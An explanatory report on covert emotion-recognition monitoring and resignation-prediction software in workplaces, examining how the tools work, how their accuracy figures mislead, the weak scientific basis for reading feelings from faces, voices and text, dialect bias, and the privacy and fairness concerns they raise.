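# Covert Emotion Monitoring and Resignation Prediction at Work: Privacy, Consent and Fairness

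## What are affect sensing and turnover prediction at work?

Affect sensing is the use of software to infer a person's emotion or mood from signals such as face, voice, text, posture or heart rate. Vendors and researchers also call it emotion recognition or emotion AI. Turnover prediction is the use of software to estimate which employees are likely to leave. An employer can use either alone, or can use inferred emotions to help predict who is about to resign. Both are forms of algorithmic management, the use of software to direct, evaluate, reward or discipline workers.

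*Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, 2023) lists facial expressions, voice patterns, gait, written messages and bodily signals among the inputs to affect sensing. Many of these are biometric data, meaning data from a person's body or behaviour, though the exact legal definition varies. The output may be a label such as "angry" or a number such as valence, a common measure of how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. Tech Brew's *Workplace surveillance gets an emotional upgrade* describes a system that the insurer MetLife has used in its call centres for years. The software analyses the energy, pace and tone of agents' voices and shows a coffee cup on the screen if an agent sounds tired. Aware, an add-on for the messaging service Slack, rates staff chats for "sentiment and toxicity".

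Turnover is employees leaving, whether voluntarily (resignation) or involuntarily (dismissal or redundancy). Prediction tools mostly target resignation, since the employer already decides whom to dismiss. They produce a resignation score, known in the trade as "flight risk", which estimates how likely an employee is to resign within a set period. To build such a tool, an analyst takes the records of past and present staff (pay, length of service, date of last promotion), marks the people who resigned, and fits a statistical model to find what tended to come before a resignation. The model then calculates a score from each current employee's record.

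Turnover prediction doesn't require emotion data, but an employer who has emotion scores can add them as columns in the same table, such as last month's average valence or its drop from the month before. The WELD study used facial-expression data from a Chinese office to test whether such columns improve on predictions from pay and length of service.

Employers were interested in their workers' feelings long before they had software to detect them. *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) traces this interest from staff surveys and interviews in the 1920s, through the personality tests of the 1960s, to the lie detectors that many employers were using by the late 1970s. Workers who filled in a questionnaire at least knew they were being asked, but affect sensing can run all day without any questions, so workers may not know it is happening.

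### Four ways monitoring can be covert

Monitoring is covert when the employee does not know that it exists, what it is for, or what the software infers, so even a visible camera can be used for covert monitoring.

The crudest method is to hide the monitoring tool. A company might install a program on its laptops that samples the webcam every few minutes and shows no icon, so the team doesn't know it exists.

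An employer can also leave the device in view but conceal its purpose. For example, staff may assume a camera at the entrance is for security when the company bought it to score their facial expressions.

Function creep is the use of data for a purpose other than the genuine one for which the employer collected them. Suppose an IT department archives messages to catch leaks of confidential files. Two years later, without any new device, the personnel department runs the archive through a program that scores mood. Roemmich and colleagues describe commercial systems that work much like this. These systems pool digital communications, security data, wearable sensor data and location records, and mine them for signs of wellbeing or emotion without the employees' knowledge.

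Sometimes an employee knows what data her employer collects but not what the employer infers from it. For example, a warehouse worker agrees to wear a company wristband that records her heart rate and sleep, and she can see the same numbers on her own phone. She does not know that her employer's software treats several nights of poor sleep in a row as a sign of low mood and raises her resignation score.

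A remedy for one kind of covertness may do nothing for another. A sign reading "CCTV in operation" would reveal a hidden camera, but it would not help the staff at the entrance, and the woman with the wristband needs to be told about the calculation. Covertness also makes the practice hard to study. Roemmich and colleagues interviewed 15 US workers, six of whom knew that they had been subject to emotion AI. The researchers deliberately included nine who were not aware of having been subject to it, since an employer can feed existing data into the software without telling anyone.

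### Why employers want the tools

The first argument for resignation scores is that they could save employers money. When someone resigns, the employer pays to advertise the job, interview candidates and train a replacement, and loses output while the post is empty and while the new person learns. With a few months' warning, the employer has time to raise the employee's pay, lighten their workload or move them away from a bad manager. The employee may also benefit, since many people would rather get a pay rise than change jobs.

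Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*, a 2026 article that first appeared in Knowable Magazine, reports that an Australian mining company cut fatigue-related accidents to almost zero with headbands that track brainwaves. Trust for London's *Data on our minds* mentions wristbands that track muscle fatigue and earbuds that measure stress. Fatigue is probably easier to monitor than mood because it is a bodily state with visible consequences. A mine can also compare its accident counts from before and after it introduced the headbands.

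Wellbeing programmes are another reason for affect sensing at work. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), at KAIST and Chung-Ang University in South Korea, argue that AI could help employees with stress, poor sleep and mood swings, particularly by helping them regulate their own emotions. *AI Is Reading Your Emotions… at Work*, by the consultancy Korn Ferry, also describes uses in training and in detecting distracted factory workers.

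Remote work then left managers unable to watch their employees in person. The Economist's *Welcome to the era of the hyper-surveilled office* cites a European Commission study in which global demand for employee-monitoring software more than doubled between April 2019 and April 2020. Turner (2022), in *The Right Way to Monitor Your Employee Productivity*, reported that the number of large employers tracking their workers had doubled since the start of the pandemic. Turner wrote for Gartner, a consulting firm whose surveys are the source of many of the figures in this field.

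Employers can fairly add that managers have always guessed who is unhappy and who might leave, often from gossip and hunches, and that software might at least guess consistently. Many managers agree. For *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. Of these managers, 60% said algorithmic tools improved their decisions. US managers commonly believed that the tools reduce bias, while managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase.

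Managers' impressions are weak evidence, however, and the research on monitoring in general is discouraging. In one of two large reviews reported by Scientific American, Cornelius König, a psychologist at Saarland University, found little evidence that electronic surveillance improves performance. In the other, Daniel Ravid, a management researcher at the University of New Mexico, combined studies with more than 23,000 subjects and found no correlation between the level of monitoring and performance. The evidence on safety is mixed. A 2020 study found that electronically monitored truck drivers were less likely to exceed their daily limit on hours but more likely to crash.

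When top-performing freelancers on the platform Upwork were allowed to switch off monitoring software but weren't told why, their productivity fell by nearly 20%. It did not fall when they were told they had earned this freedom through good work, so the explanation may have mattered more than the software.

These studies mostly concern keystrokes, cameras and location, and emotion scores might do better or worse. Roemmich and colleagues judged in 2023 that the claimed benefits of emotion AI to organisations lacked firm scientific support. IT Brew's *When monitoring employees be ready to answer why* (2026) cites a September 2025 Gartner report, which found that employees who felt "overmonitored" were up to 24% less inclined to stay. Unhappy employees may be quicker to feel overmonitored, so the figure does not prove that monitoring makes people leave. Still, it should worry employers who buy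 monitoring tools to keep staff.

### How to read an accuracy figure

Researchers usually evaluate resignation models with one of two metrics. In a small invented example that illustrates both, a model scores four employees in January, and the employer checks in December who has resigned.

| Employee | Score in January | Outcome by December |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | Resigned in month 9 |
| Ben | 60 | Stayed |
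| Chloe | 40 | Resigned in month 3 |
| Dev | 20 | Stayed |

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen leaver above a randomly chosen stayer. Here, Ana and Chloe left and Ben and Dev stayed, which makes four leaver-stayer pairs. The model ranks three pairs correctly but scores Chloe below Ben, so its AUC is 0.75. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0.

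AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the model halved every score, to 40, 30, 20 and 10, the AUC would still be 0.75. So a high AUC does not mean a person with a score of 80 has an 80% chance of leaving.

The concordance index also takes account of when people left. It is the share of comparable pairs of employees for which the model correctly predicts who leaves first. Again, 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A pair is comparable if the employer knows which of the two left first. Ben and Dev are not comparable, because both are still there. That leaves five pairs: the four from before, plus Ana and Chloe. The model gets this new pair wrong, because it gave Ana the higher score but Chloe left six months earlier. It therefore gets three of the five pairs right, for an index of 0.6. The same model on the same people has an AUC of 0.75, which is a good reason not to compare an AUC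 from one study with a concordance index from another.

Leakage can badly inflate either number. It occurs when researchers test a model with information that would not be available when the prediction is needed. Suppose the analyst, working from December's files, adds a column for whether the employee has had a handover meeting. Only Ana and Chloe have, and the AUC jumps to 1.0. But in January, when the manager wants the warning, that column is blank for all four employees. If the model relies entirely on that column, it gives everyone the same score, and because ties count as half right, the true AUC is 0.5.

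Leakage is often harder to spot than that. An analyst might give the model the number of days in the year on which a camera recorded each employee's face. Chloe left in March, so her total will be small, and the model will appear to predict her resignation from a count that is low because she had already gone.

### How common are the tools?

General monitoring is widespread. In the OECD survey, 90% of US managers said their firms used at least one algorithmic tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average for the four European countries was 79%, and the figure for Japan was 40%. For monitoring tools alone, the figures were about 90% in the US, 67% in the European countries and 32% in Japan.

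These numbers are based on a broad definition. The OECD asked about fifteen uses of software, and a firm that only used software to allocate work schedules would count as an adopter. Two of the fifteen come close to affect sensing: monitoring the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails, and monitoring fatigue or alertness. None is resignation prediction. More than three-quarters of US managers reported ten or more of the tools, but a firm can reach ten without using either of the two close to affect sensing. European firms were less likely to adopt tools that draw on calls, emails, health or location than tools that track working time or finished tasks.

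Reports from 2026 have the same limitation. In a Gartner survey cited by IT Brew, 69% of respondents said their organisation monitors them, and 35% said it examines activity on work devices such as laptops and phones. Employees can only report what they know or suspect, so these figures may miss covert monitoring. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026), a Financial Times column, cites Gartner as saying that nearly two-thirds of large US companies monitor employees "in some form", which can mean anything from location tracking to screenshots. The column also lists patent filings on emotion sensing by Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. These filings show interest, but companies never commercialise most of their patents.

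Market forecasts are no help, because they probably don't count the same products. Corvite and colleagues put the emotion AI industry at roughly $23 billion in 2022. Tech Brew reports a forecast of $9 billion by 2030, while *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (2025), an article in the magazine Interactions, cites one of $446.6 billion by 2032, almost fifty times as much.

### The claim that half of large US employers use emotion AI

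University of Michigan researcher Nazanin Andalibi wrote in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the general public, that over 50% of large US employers use emotion AI to infer employees' internal states, and that the practice grew during the pandemic. The OECD's *Workplace Emotion-Tracking AI Raises Privacy and Discrimination Concerns* (2024), an AI-generated summary on the organisation's incident-monitoring site, repeats the claim as fact.

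The order of the links in the reprint of Andalibi (2024), *Emotion-tracking AI on the job*, suggests that the source is *The Future of Employee Monitoring*, a 2019 article by Brian Kropp of Gartner. According to Cifolelli's *The Explosion of Employee Monitoring Technology*, Gartner found that more than 50% of 239 large corporations used some type of "nontraditional" monitoring, up from 30% in 2015. The term covered analysis of the text of emails and social-media messages, records of who meets whom, biometric data and the use of office space, so an employer that only logged which desks were occupied could qualify. The reported figures also differ. *Watching the Workers*, from SHRM, a professional body for personnel managers, quotes Kropp as giving 46% for 2018 and projecting more than 50% for 2019.

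*Employers are arming themselves with new, more aggressive technology* (2019), a press article, reports that Gartner's 2018 survey of employers in the United States, Europe and Canada found that 22% collected data on employees' movements, 17% on computer use and 13% on fitness, while 7% monitored the text of emails. Emotion is not among these categories. The survey also predates the pandemic by two years, so it cannot show that monitoring grew during it.

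Another Gartner document may have contributed to the claim. Roemmich and colleagues, including Andalibi, had cited a 2021 Gartner paper for the estimate that 50% of US employers would use emotion AI to monitor mental wellbeing by 2024. That is much closer to the claim's wording, but it is a forecast. Perhaps someone conflated the two figures, though the links point only to the earlier article. In a 2025 piece in Interactions, Andalibi omits the number and says only that use is rising.

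## How does software turn a face or voice into an emotion score?

To build affect-sensing software, developers collect thousands of photographs, voice clips or messages, have people label the emotion in each, and adjust a statistical model until its output matches the labels. The model then scores new faces or voices by their resemblance to the labelled ones. *WELD* (Sun, 2025) describes in detail one such system, which scored 38 employees and interns of a Chinese software company over 30.5 months.

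### From ceiling camera to daily average

Four ceiling cameras filmed the desks. The company already used them for security, so the staff saw no new equipment. A face detector found and cropped any faces in the video frames. The system then matched each face to an employee, and a mistake at this step would put one person's frown in a colleague's record.

Next, a neural network gave each face a probability for each of seven categories: neutral, happy, sad, surprised, fearful, disgusted and angry. The seven probabilities always add up to 1. The network was a commercial product. Its developers had trained it on large collections of labelled photographs, mostly from the web, and then adjusted it for Asian faces. The labels recorded how the faces looked to other people, not what the people in the photographs felt.

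The system scored each person at most once every ten seconds, and only while their face was in the camera's view, so someone who spent the day in meetings had few readings. In the first version of the study, the number of records per person ranges from 60 to 187,933, and three people account for 52.3% of the total. The software then averaged the readings by hour and by day.

To turn the seven probabilities into one number, the first version uses this formula:

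valence = happy − sad − 0.5 × angry − 0.5 × fear

The result lies between −1 and +1. Suppose one reading of an employee, Mei, is 0.60 neutral, 0.15 happy, 0.10 sad, 0.10 angry, 0.02 fear, 0.02 surprised and 0.01 disgusted. Her valence is 0.15 − 0.10 − 0.05 − 0.01, or −0.01. Disgust has no weight in the formula, so a face that the network scores as pure disgust gets a valence of 0, the same as a neutral face. Sadness counts twice as much as anger or fear, and another researcher could reasonably have chosen different weights.

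Sun defines volatility as the standard deviation of valence over a moving window of time, which is roughly how far the readings stray from their average. If Mei's valence is −0.1, 0 and 0.1 on three days and a colleague's is −0.3, 0 and 0.3, both average 0, but Mei's volatility is 0.1 and the colleague's is 0.3. Sun treats high volatility as a sign of emotional instability and uses it to help predict resignations. But volatility also rises with measurement error. An employee who often turns her head, or sits where the sunlight changes, may get scores that vary more than those of a colleague with the same moods.

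### What an inflated anger score does

In the 2026 version of the study, the mean probability of "angry" is 0.194, compared with about 0.05 in standard benchmarks. The difference more likely comes from the network overestimating anger than from unusually angry workers. A ceiling camera films people from above as they read screens, and a lowered head or a brow drawn in concentration can resemble a scowl.

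Because the seven probabilities add up to 1, the surplus of 0.144 must come out of the other six. If it comes entirely from "neutral", which has no weight in the formula, valence falls by half of 0.144, or 0.072. That is more than the 0.062 difference between weekdays and weekends in the 2026 version. If the surplus comes entirely from "happy", valence falls by 0.216. If it comes entirely from "sad", valence rises by 0.072, making the office look more cheerful than it should.

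This error probably varies from person to person, so it may not cancel out when weekday and weekend scores are compared, as a constant error would. Employees' mean anger scores range from 0.10 to 0.36, a difference equivalent to 0.13 in valence, or about twice the gap between weekday and weekend scores. Some employees may be angrier than others, and some may just have stern faces. If the stern-faced employees rarely come in on Saturdays, the weekend average goes up without anyone feeling better. The scores also shifted between two batches of recordings, V2 and V3, so an employee's valence could change because the measurement had changed.

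In the 2026 version, Sun addresses the problem by repeating analyses with the weight on anger set to zero and by recalibrating the anger scores. Setting the weight to zero works if the excess anger probability came from "neutral", but if it came from "happy" or "sad", those probabilities would still be too low. Recalibration can correct the office average and still leave a stern-faced employee's anger score too high.

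The weekend gap is hard to trust. The first version reported mean valence of −0.209 on weekdays and +0.192 at weekends, a gap of 0.401, and presented this as confirmation that people recover when they are away from work. The 2026 gap for the same office is less than a sixth as large.

### What agreement with human raters measures

Sun also compared the network's labels with human ones. Two graduate students, trained in a standard method of coding facial movements, looked at 1,000 video frames for three seconds each and chose the dominant emotion. They agreed with each other on 91.5% of frames and settled the rest in discussion with a third expert. The network's top label matched the final human label on 88.2% of frames.

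The 88.2% measures how often the software and the raters gave an expression the same label. Nobody asked the employees how they felt, so the figure doesn't show whether the labels matched their feelings. For example, a developer might lower her brow while hunting for a bug, which she enjoys. If the raters choose "angry" and the network's highest score is also for "angry", the frame counts as a success. If every frame were like this one, agreement would be 100% even though every label was wrong. To test whether the scores match feelings, a researcher would have to ask employees repeatedly how they felt at the time and compare their answers with the scores.

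The network could also inflate anger scores and still agree closely with the raters, because the raters judged only the dominant emotion. A frame that scores 0.70 for "neutral" and 0.05 for "angry" counts as neutral, and so does one that scores 0.55 and 0.20. The raters would agree with the network on both frames, but the second frame's valence is 0.075 lower.

Another accuracy figure in the first version is even less informative. A random forest, a common type of statistical model, classified the emotion in each record with 89.3% accuracy. But the "correct" answer was whichever of the seven probabilities was highest, and the model had all seven among its inputs, so picking the largest would have scored 100%.

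A probability of 0.9 for "angry" also doesn't necessarily mean there is a 90% chance that the employee is angry. In *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, Inoshita (2026) argues that a model's high confidence is no evidence that it has recovered what an emotion means. When many people label the same example, they disagree. Some of that disagreement comes from having too few labellers, but some persists however many there are, because the example is ambiguous. With a realistic number of labellers, nobody can estimate well how much disagreement would remain for a single example.

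Inoshita concludes that the person who has the emotion should have the final say about its meaning. This relies on the moral premise, which Inoshita states openly, that nobody should treat a system's output as authoritative about something the system cannot recover. I think the argument works better against the software's authority than for the employee's, because Inoshita defines an emotion's meaning by the labels other people would give it. The employee's authority depends on the further point that she knows the context and those people don't.

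### Do faces reveal feelings?

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence for the "common view" that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a distinctive facial expression. For a scowl to reveal anger, angry people must usually scowl and people who scowl must usually be angry, across situations and cultures.

Angry people often don't scowl. The review cites a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants that found an average correlation of 0.31 between an emotion and its expected expression, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People made the expected face in only 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion.

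Much less is known about how often people make the face without the emotion, because most studies don't report it. Barrett and colleagues give discouraging examples, including two studies of winning judo fighters. Whether a fighter was interacting with an audience predicted a supposedly genuine smile better than the fighter's reported happiness did.

*Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, a release from the Association for Psychological Science, quotes Barrett as saying that people scowl about 25% of the time when angry, and also scowl when they are not. In a hypothetical example, an employee is angry in 40 of 1,000 moments and scowls in 10 of them. She also scowls in 5% of the other 960 moments, or 48 times, from concentration, confusion or bad eyesight. A program that detected every scowl and treated each one as anger would miss 30 of the 40 angry moments, and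 48 of its 58 anger alerts would be false.

People from different cultures can read the same expression differently. Americans associate a wide-eyed, gasping face with fear, but Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea read it as a threat. People's faces also match the expected expressions much better when researchers ask them to pose an emotion than when they react spontaneously, so a network may do well on posed photographs but badly in an office.

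Even professional actors express the same emotion in different ways. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. Viewers also judged the faces differently when they knew the scenario, and a ceiling camera does not record the scenario behind an expression.

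Barrett and colleagues conclude that the meaning of a facial movement depends heavily on the person and the situation, not that faces are meaningless. Some defenders of the field think this undersells the evidence. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) responds to a later meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols, whose figures appear above. It argues that the link they found is 1.5 times the size of the average effect in social psychology, and would be larger if they had not excluded some relevant studies. This is a good argument that a link exists, but an employer who scores individuals needs much more than that, because a correlation of 0.31 leaves about 90% of the variation unexplained.

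Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) give the best reply in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*. They argue that researchers have been looking for too few emotions and too simple a set of faces. They collected 45,231 recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos, along with reports of what the viewers felt. From the average expression of everyone who watched a video, they could predict the average feeling, with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. Facial expressions predicted at least 12 distinct kinds of experience, so faces carry more information than studies of six textbook expressions suggest.

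The correlations fell to 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan when based on a single person's reaction. Even these figures concern what the average viewer felt, not what the person in the recording felt. The conditions were also favourable, because the researchers told participants to use their faces expressively after some people in pilot studies said they had suppressed their reactions. Employees trying to look professional may suppress their expressions. When the study appeared, Cowen, the lead author, worked at Hume AI, which develops emotion-sensing software.

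These results support estimates of how a group reacts to a shared event, such as an audience watching a film, much better than they support a score for one employee. Averaging one employee's readings over a day, as in WELD, reduces random errors but not consistent ones, such as reading that employee's resting face as angry.

Cowen and colleagues also found that people in Japan showed many emotions much less intensely than people in North America and Europe, even when they reported similar feelings. Models trained in one country worked far better in the other once the researchers adjusted for each country's usual intensity. Without that adjustment, a multinational company could mistakenly conclude that reserved employees in Tokyo were unhappy. The Japanese sample was only 61 people, though, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

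### Voice

Voice programs analyse features such as pitch, loudness and pace, or use a neural network that learns directly from recordings. Many estimate valence (how positive or negative the speaker's emotion is) and activation (how calm or excited the speaker is). Activation comes across mainly in the sound of the voice, and valence more in the words.

*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested whether models trained on listeners' labels can predict how speakers rate their own feelings. The researchers trained models on podcast speech and applied them to 273 monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings straight afterwards. On a measure of agreement where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is none, the audio model scored 0.48 for activation against listeners' labels, but only 0.03 against the speakers' own ratings. For valence, most models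 scored between 0.26 and 0.34 against the speakers' ratings.

The human listeners' activation labels showed no agreement with the speakers' ratings either, so the model had learned to reproduce judgements that were poor guides to the speakers' feelings. This should worry buyers of call-centre software like MetLife's, which relies on energy, pace and tone. The comparison is imperfect, because tiredness is not quite the same as low activation and the speakers were recorded in monologues rather than customer calls.

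Agreement depended heavily on how personally significant a passage was to the speaker, which El-Tawil and colleagues rated with a large language model. The best agreement on valence was 0.8 for the most significant passages and close to zero for the least significant. A refund policy read out by an agent would probably rate near the bottom of that scale. The models also did better on acted conversations whose speakers rated themselves after watching the recordings, so a vendor that tests its product on acted speech may overstate how well it works.

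### Wearable sensors

Wristbands typically measure the pulse by shining light into the skin, and some also measure sweat with electrodes. Software converts the readings into an estimate of stress or arousal. But anger, climbing stairs, strong coffee, a fever or good news can all make the heart race, so even an accurate heart rate gives little indication of whether the feeling is pleasant. Movement or a loose strap can also make the reading inaccurate. Comparing an employee's readings with her usual ones removes some differences between people, but it doesn't show whether a bad meeting or the coffee she drank before it raised her heart rate.

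Labeling is a problem for bodily signals too. Barrett and colleagues point out that every measure of emotion involves some human inference. A researcher who gives people electric shocks and labels their readings "fear" assumes they felt fear and not irritation. A developer who labels every reading from a difficult task as "stress" makes a similar assumption.

### Text and large language models

Programs that score written messages often misread professional jargon. *BurnRiSc* (2026), a study of burnout screening among open-source software developers, notes that general-purpose tools score "kill" and "execute" as negative, though programmers use them to mean stopping and running a program. Training on developers' own messages helps. A model trained this way sorted messages into positive, negative and neutral with an F1 score of 0.889. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms, and its maximum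 is 1.

Exhaustion is harder to detect than a positive or negative tone. The same researchers scored messages by how closely they resembled descriptions of exhaustion or disengagement, then checked a sample of 90 by hand. They judged about 68% of the high-scoring messages to be genuine. Sarcasm was the main source of false positives, so a team that jokes about its workload could look burnt out.

Large language models can take more of the context into account. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 729 posts from 123 social media users in the United States, who labelled the emotions they had expressed from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then labelled the same posts. The models' average F1 was 0.40, compared with 0.32 for human readers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer and 0.28 for other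 readers. On average across the emotions, the models found half of those the writers had reported, but only 38% of the labels they assigned matched the writer's own.

With so many categories, near misses such as labeling anger as annoyance count as errors, so the models might do better at separating good moods from bad. The models date from 2024, and current ones may be more accurate. But the text came from social media posts, and employees probably leave more of their feelings out of a message to a manager, where even a better model could not detect feelings that the text doesn't show.

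Emotion software also misreads some groups more often than others. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested emotion models on 875 tweets, some rich in African American Vernacular English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. For the dialect-rich tweets, the researchers took the correct labels only from African American annotators fluent in the dialect. Models based on GPT and on BERT, an older language model, falsely detected anger more than twice as often in the dialect as in general American English. SpanEmo, a popular emotion model, had a false anger rate of 25% in general American English and 60% in the dialect.

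If an employer used SpanEmo on staff chats and the same rates held, it would label 60 of every 100 non-angry messages in the dialect as angry, compared with 25 of every 100 in general American English. Two equally contented employees could have quite different mood records because of how they write. More training data would not necessarily help, since a model trained on outsiders' labels also learns their misreadings.

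## How well can software predict who will resign?

In two large public tests on real workforces, resignation models ranked an employee who left as a higher risk than one who stayed about 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some sellers have claimed 95% accuracy without publishing how they measured it. Even a fairly good model is usually wrong about most of the people it flags, because most employees don't resign in any given year.

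### How a resignation model is built

An analyst picks a past date, gathers what the employer knew about each employee on that date, and adds whether they later left. Milsom, Zasada and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Applied to NHS Electronic Staff Records Identifies Key Areas*, did this for Ashford and St Peter's, a hospital trust in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). They took the staff list each 31 March, recorded variables such as age, salary and distance from home to work, and marked who had left a year later. The data covered 8,753 people in 48,293 rows, because someone who stayed for five years appears five times.

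Deciding which departures to count is difficult. Milsom and colleagues excluded redundancies, deaths and the junior doctors who change hospitals every 6 to 12 months. They did not exclude retirements, so their model partly predicts who will retire. Researchers who can't see personnel files have to infer departures from other evidence, such as a new employer listed on someone's online profile.

The analyst also chooses a prediction window, the period in which a departure counts. *Employee Turnover Prediction* (Liu and Ge, 2025) used six months, roughly the time a firm needs to act on a warning, and also tried twelve. Among the 82,862 US technology workers in its test, 7.0% left within six months and 11.4% within twelve. With a longer window, more warnings come true, but a manager learns less about when someone will leave.

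The next step is to fit a classifier, a model that predicts whether an employee will leave within the window. Two popular kinds, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, combine many small decision trees, each of which sorts employees by questions such as whether they have less than two years' service.

A survival model estimates when people will leave. It works with the hazard, which is the chance that someone who is still employed leaves in, say, the next month. In the Cox model, a common version, the formula is:

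hazard = baseline hazard at that length of service × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The x's are the employee's characteristics, and the b's are weights that the analyst estimates from past departures. Suppose the baseline hazard stays at 1% a month and a long commute multiplies it by 1.5. Over a year, someone with a short commute has an 11% chance of leaving, compared with 17% for someone with a long commute.

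Survival models make better use of data on recent recruits. If an employee started four months ago, nobody knows yet whether she will stay a year, so a one-year classifier can't learn from her record. A survival model can still use the fact that she has stayed at least four months. Survival models aren't necessarily more accurate, though. In Liu and Ge's six-month test, the Cox model, a type of survival model, had an AUC of 0.667, compared with 0.696 for gradient-boosted trees.

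Finally, the analyst tests the model on departures that were not used to build it. Liu and Ge fitted their model to the first half of 2015, tuned it on the second half and tested it on 2016. This matches an employer's situation, since an employer can only learn from past resignations. Milsom and colleagues tested their model on a fifth of their records, held back from the same years as the rest. This is an easier test because the model has already been trained on other people who faced the same job market.

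A model can also go out of date. Lewis (2021) points out in *Should I Stay or Should I Go* that the pandemic changed people's reasons for staying or leaving, so patterns from 2019 were a poor guide to 2021. At Ashford and St Peter's, departures fell in 2019–20 and then rose.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees will resign in the next year. Its model correctly flags 70% of those who will leave and wrongly flags 20% of those who will stay.

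| | Resign | Stay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 180 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 720 | 750 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 70 of the 250 flags (28%) are correct. The model misclassifies a much smaller share of stayers than of leavers, but there are nine times as many stayers, so false alarms outnumber correct flags.

The share of a model's flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate, which is the proportion of staff who resign. If 60% of a model's flags were correct in a call centre where 30% of staff resign each year, only 16% would be correct in an office where 5% resign, assuming the same error rates.

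This also makes accuracy a poor measure. The model in the table is right about 790 of the 1,000 people, so its accuracy is 79%. A useless program that predicted nobody would resign would be right about 900 of them, an accuracy of 90%.

A 28% hit rate can still be useful. If the company can hold 250 career conversations, choosing people at random would reach about 25 future leavers, while following the flags would reach 70. Whether that gain justifies using the software depends on what else managers do with the 180 mistaken flags.

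An employer that acts on the model's flags also makes them harder to check. If the model flags an engineer, her manager gives her a pay rise and she stays, the employer can't tell whether she would have left without it. To check the model's accuracy, the employer would have to withhold some of the scores from managers, ideally chosen at random, and see how many of those employees left.

### What Hewlett-Packard and IBM claimed

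Hewlett-Packard (HP) built one of the first well-known resignation scores in 2011. The fullest account is *Predictive Analytics* (2013), an article by the consultant Eric Siegel for INFORMS, a professional society of analysts. Two HP analysts in Bangalore, Gitali Halder and Anindya Dey, compiled two years of data on salaries, raises, job ratings and job rotations, marked who had quit, and scored all of the company's roughly 330,000 workers. Halder said the employees did not know about the model.

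Unsurprisingly, people with higher pay, more raises and better ratings were less likely to quit. Promotion also lowered the risk across the company as a whole. But in the team that calculated sales staff's pay, people with more promotions were more likely to quit unless they had also received a larger pay rise. A promotion with only a small raise may mainly have helped them find a job elsewhere.

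HP said that the 40% of employees with the highest scores included 75% of those who would quit. Siegel calls this almost twice as good as guessing, which is correct but leaves out the false alarms. If 10% of staff quit, the top 400 of every 1,000 employees would include 75 who quit and 325 who stayed, so only 19% of those flagged would quit. On the same assumption, the AUC would be around 0.7, similar to that of models researchers have tested since.

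HP never published its false-alarm rate, or enough about its test to show whether the 75% came from employees whose data wasn't used to build the model. It credited the scores with helping to cut turnover in the sales-pay team from 20% in some regions to 15%. The team had about 300 members, so the drop amounts to at most 15 resignations a year, and unusually high turnover often falls without any help. The well-known $300 million in savings was HP's data scientists' estimate of what a companywide version could save, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Siegel quotes in *HP Piloted Program to Predict Which Workers Would Quit*. The report describes the system as a pilot.

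IBM made a much bolder claim in 2019, when its chief executive, Ginni Rometty, told CNBC that it could predict with 95% accuracy which employees were likely to leave in the next six months. According to Arkansas Online (2019), the tool analysed thousands of pieces of data and prompted managers to act, and IBM was using it internally and selling it to clients. Rometty would not explain what CNBC called "the secret sauce" in a report reposted in *IBM artificial intelligence can predict with 95% accuracy* (pbokelly, 2019).

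IBM never published what the 95% measured, nor the test design, the number of false alarms or the turnover rate. If it was the share of all predictions that were right, it might mean very little, because in a company where 5% of staff leave every six months, predicting that everyone will stay for the next six months is 95% accurate. It could instead have been the share of leavers that the tool caught, which any tool can raise by flagging more people. If 95% of the people it flagged really did leave, that would be extraordinary, but it would still matter how many people IBM had flagged.

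In SHRM's *How to Identify Your Company's Flight Risks*, IBM's head of personnel, Diane Gherson, said the company used to test hypotheses about who might leave, whereas AI finds the patterns without them. This can uncover things nobody thought to look for, like HP's finding about promotions. It also makes testing on new data more important, because a program that searches thousands of variables will find some that match past resignations by chance.

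### Personnel records

Most of the evidence is about data that employers already hold. According to SHRM, resignation scores are usually based on engagement at work, time since the last promotion, absence, changes in performance ratings, and sometimes commuting time or LinkedIn activity.

Personnel records at Ashford and St Peter's were a weak guide to which employees would leave. About 11% of staff left each year, and Milsom and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.65. It correctly flagged 50% of the leavers and wrongly flagged 27% of the stayers. For every 1,000 employees, that means 55 correct flags and about 240 false ones, so 19% of the flags were right. The model was 70% accurate, whereas predicting that nobody would leave would have been 89% accurate.

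The researchers concluded that the model was not suitable for predictions about individuals. They compared it to car insurance, where an insurer can know that young drivers have more crashes without knowing which of them will crash. People also resign for reasons that are not in personnel files, such as a partner's new job or a bad atmosphere on the ward.

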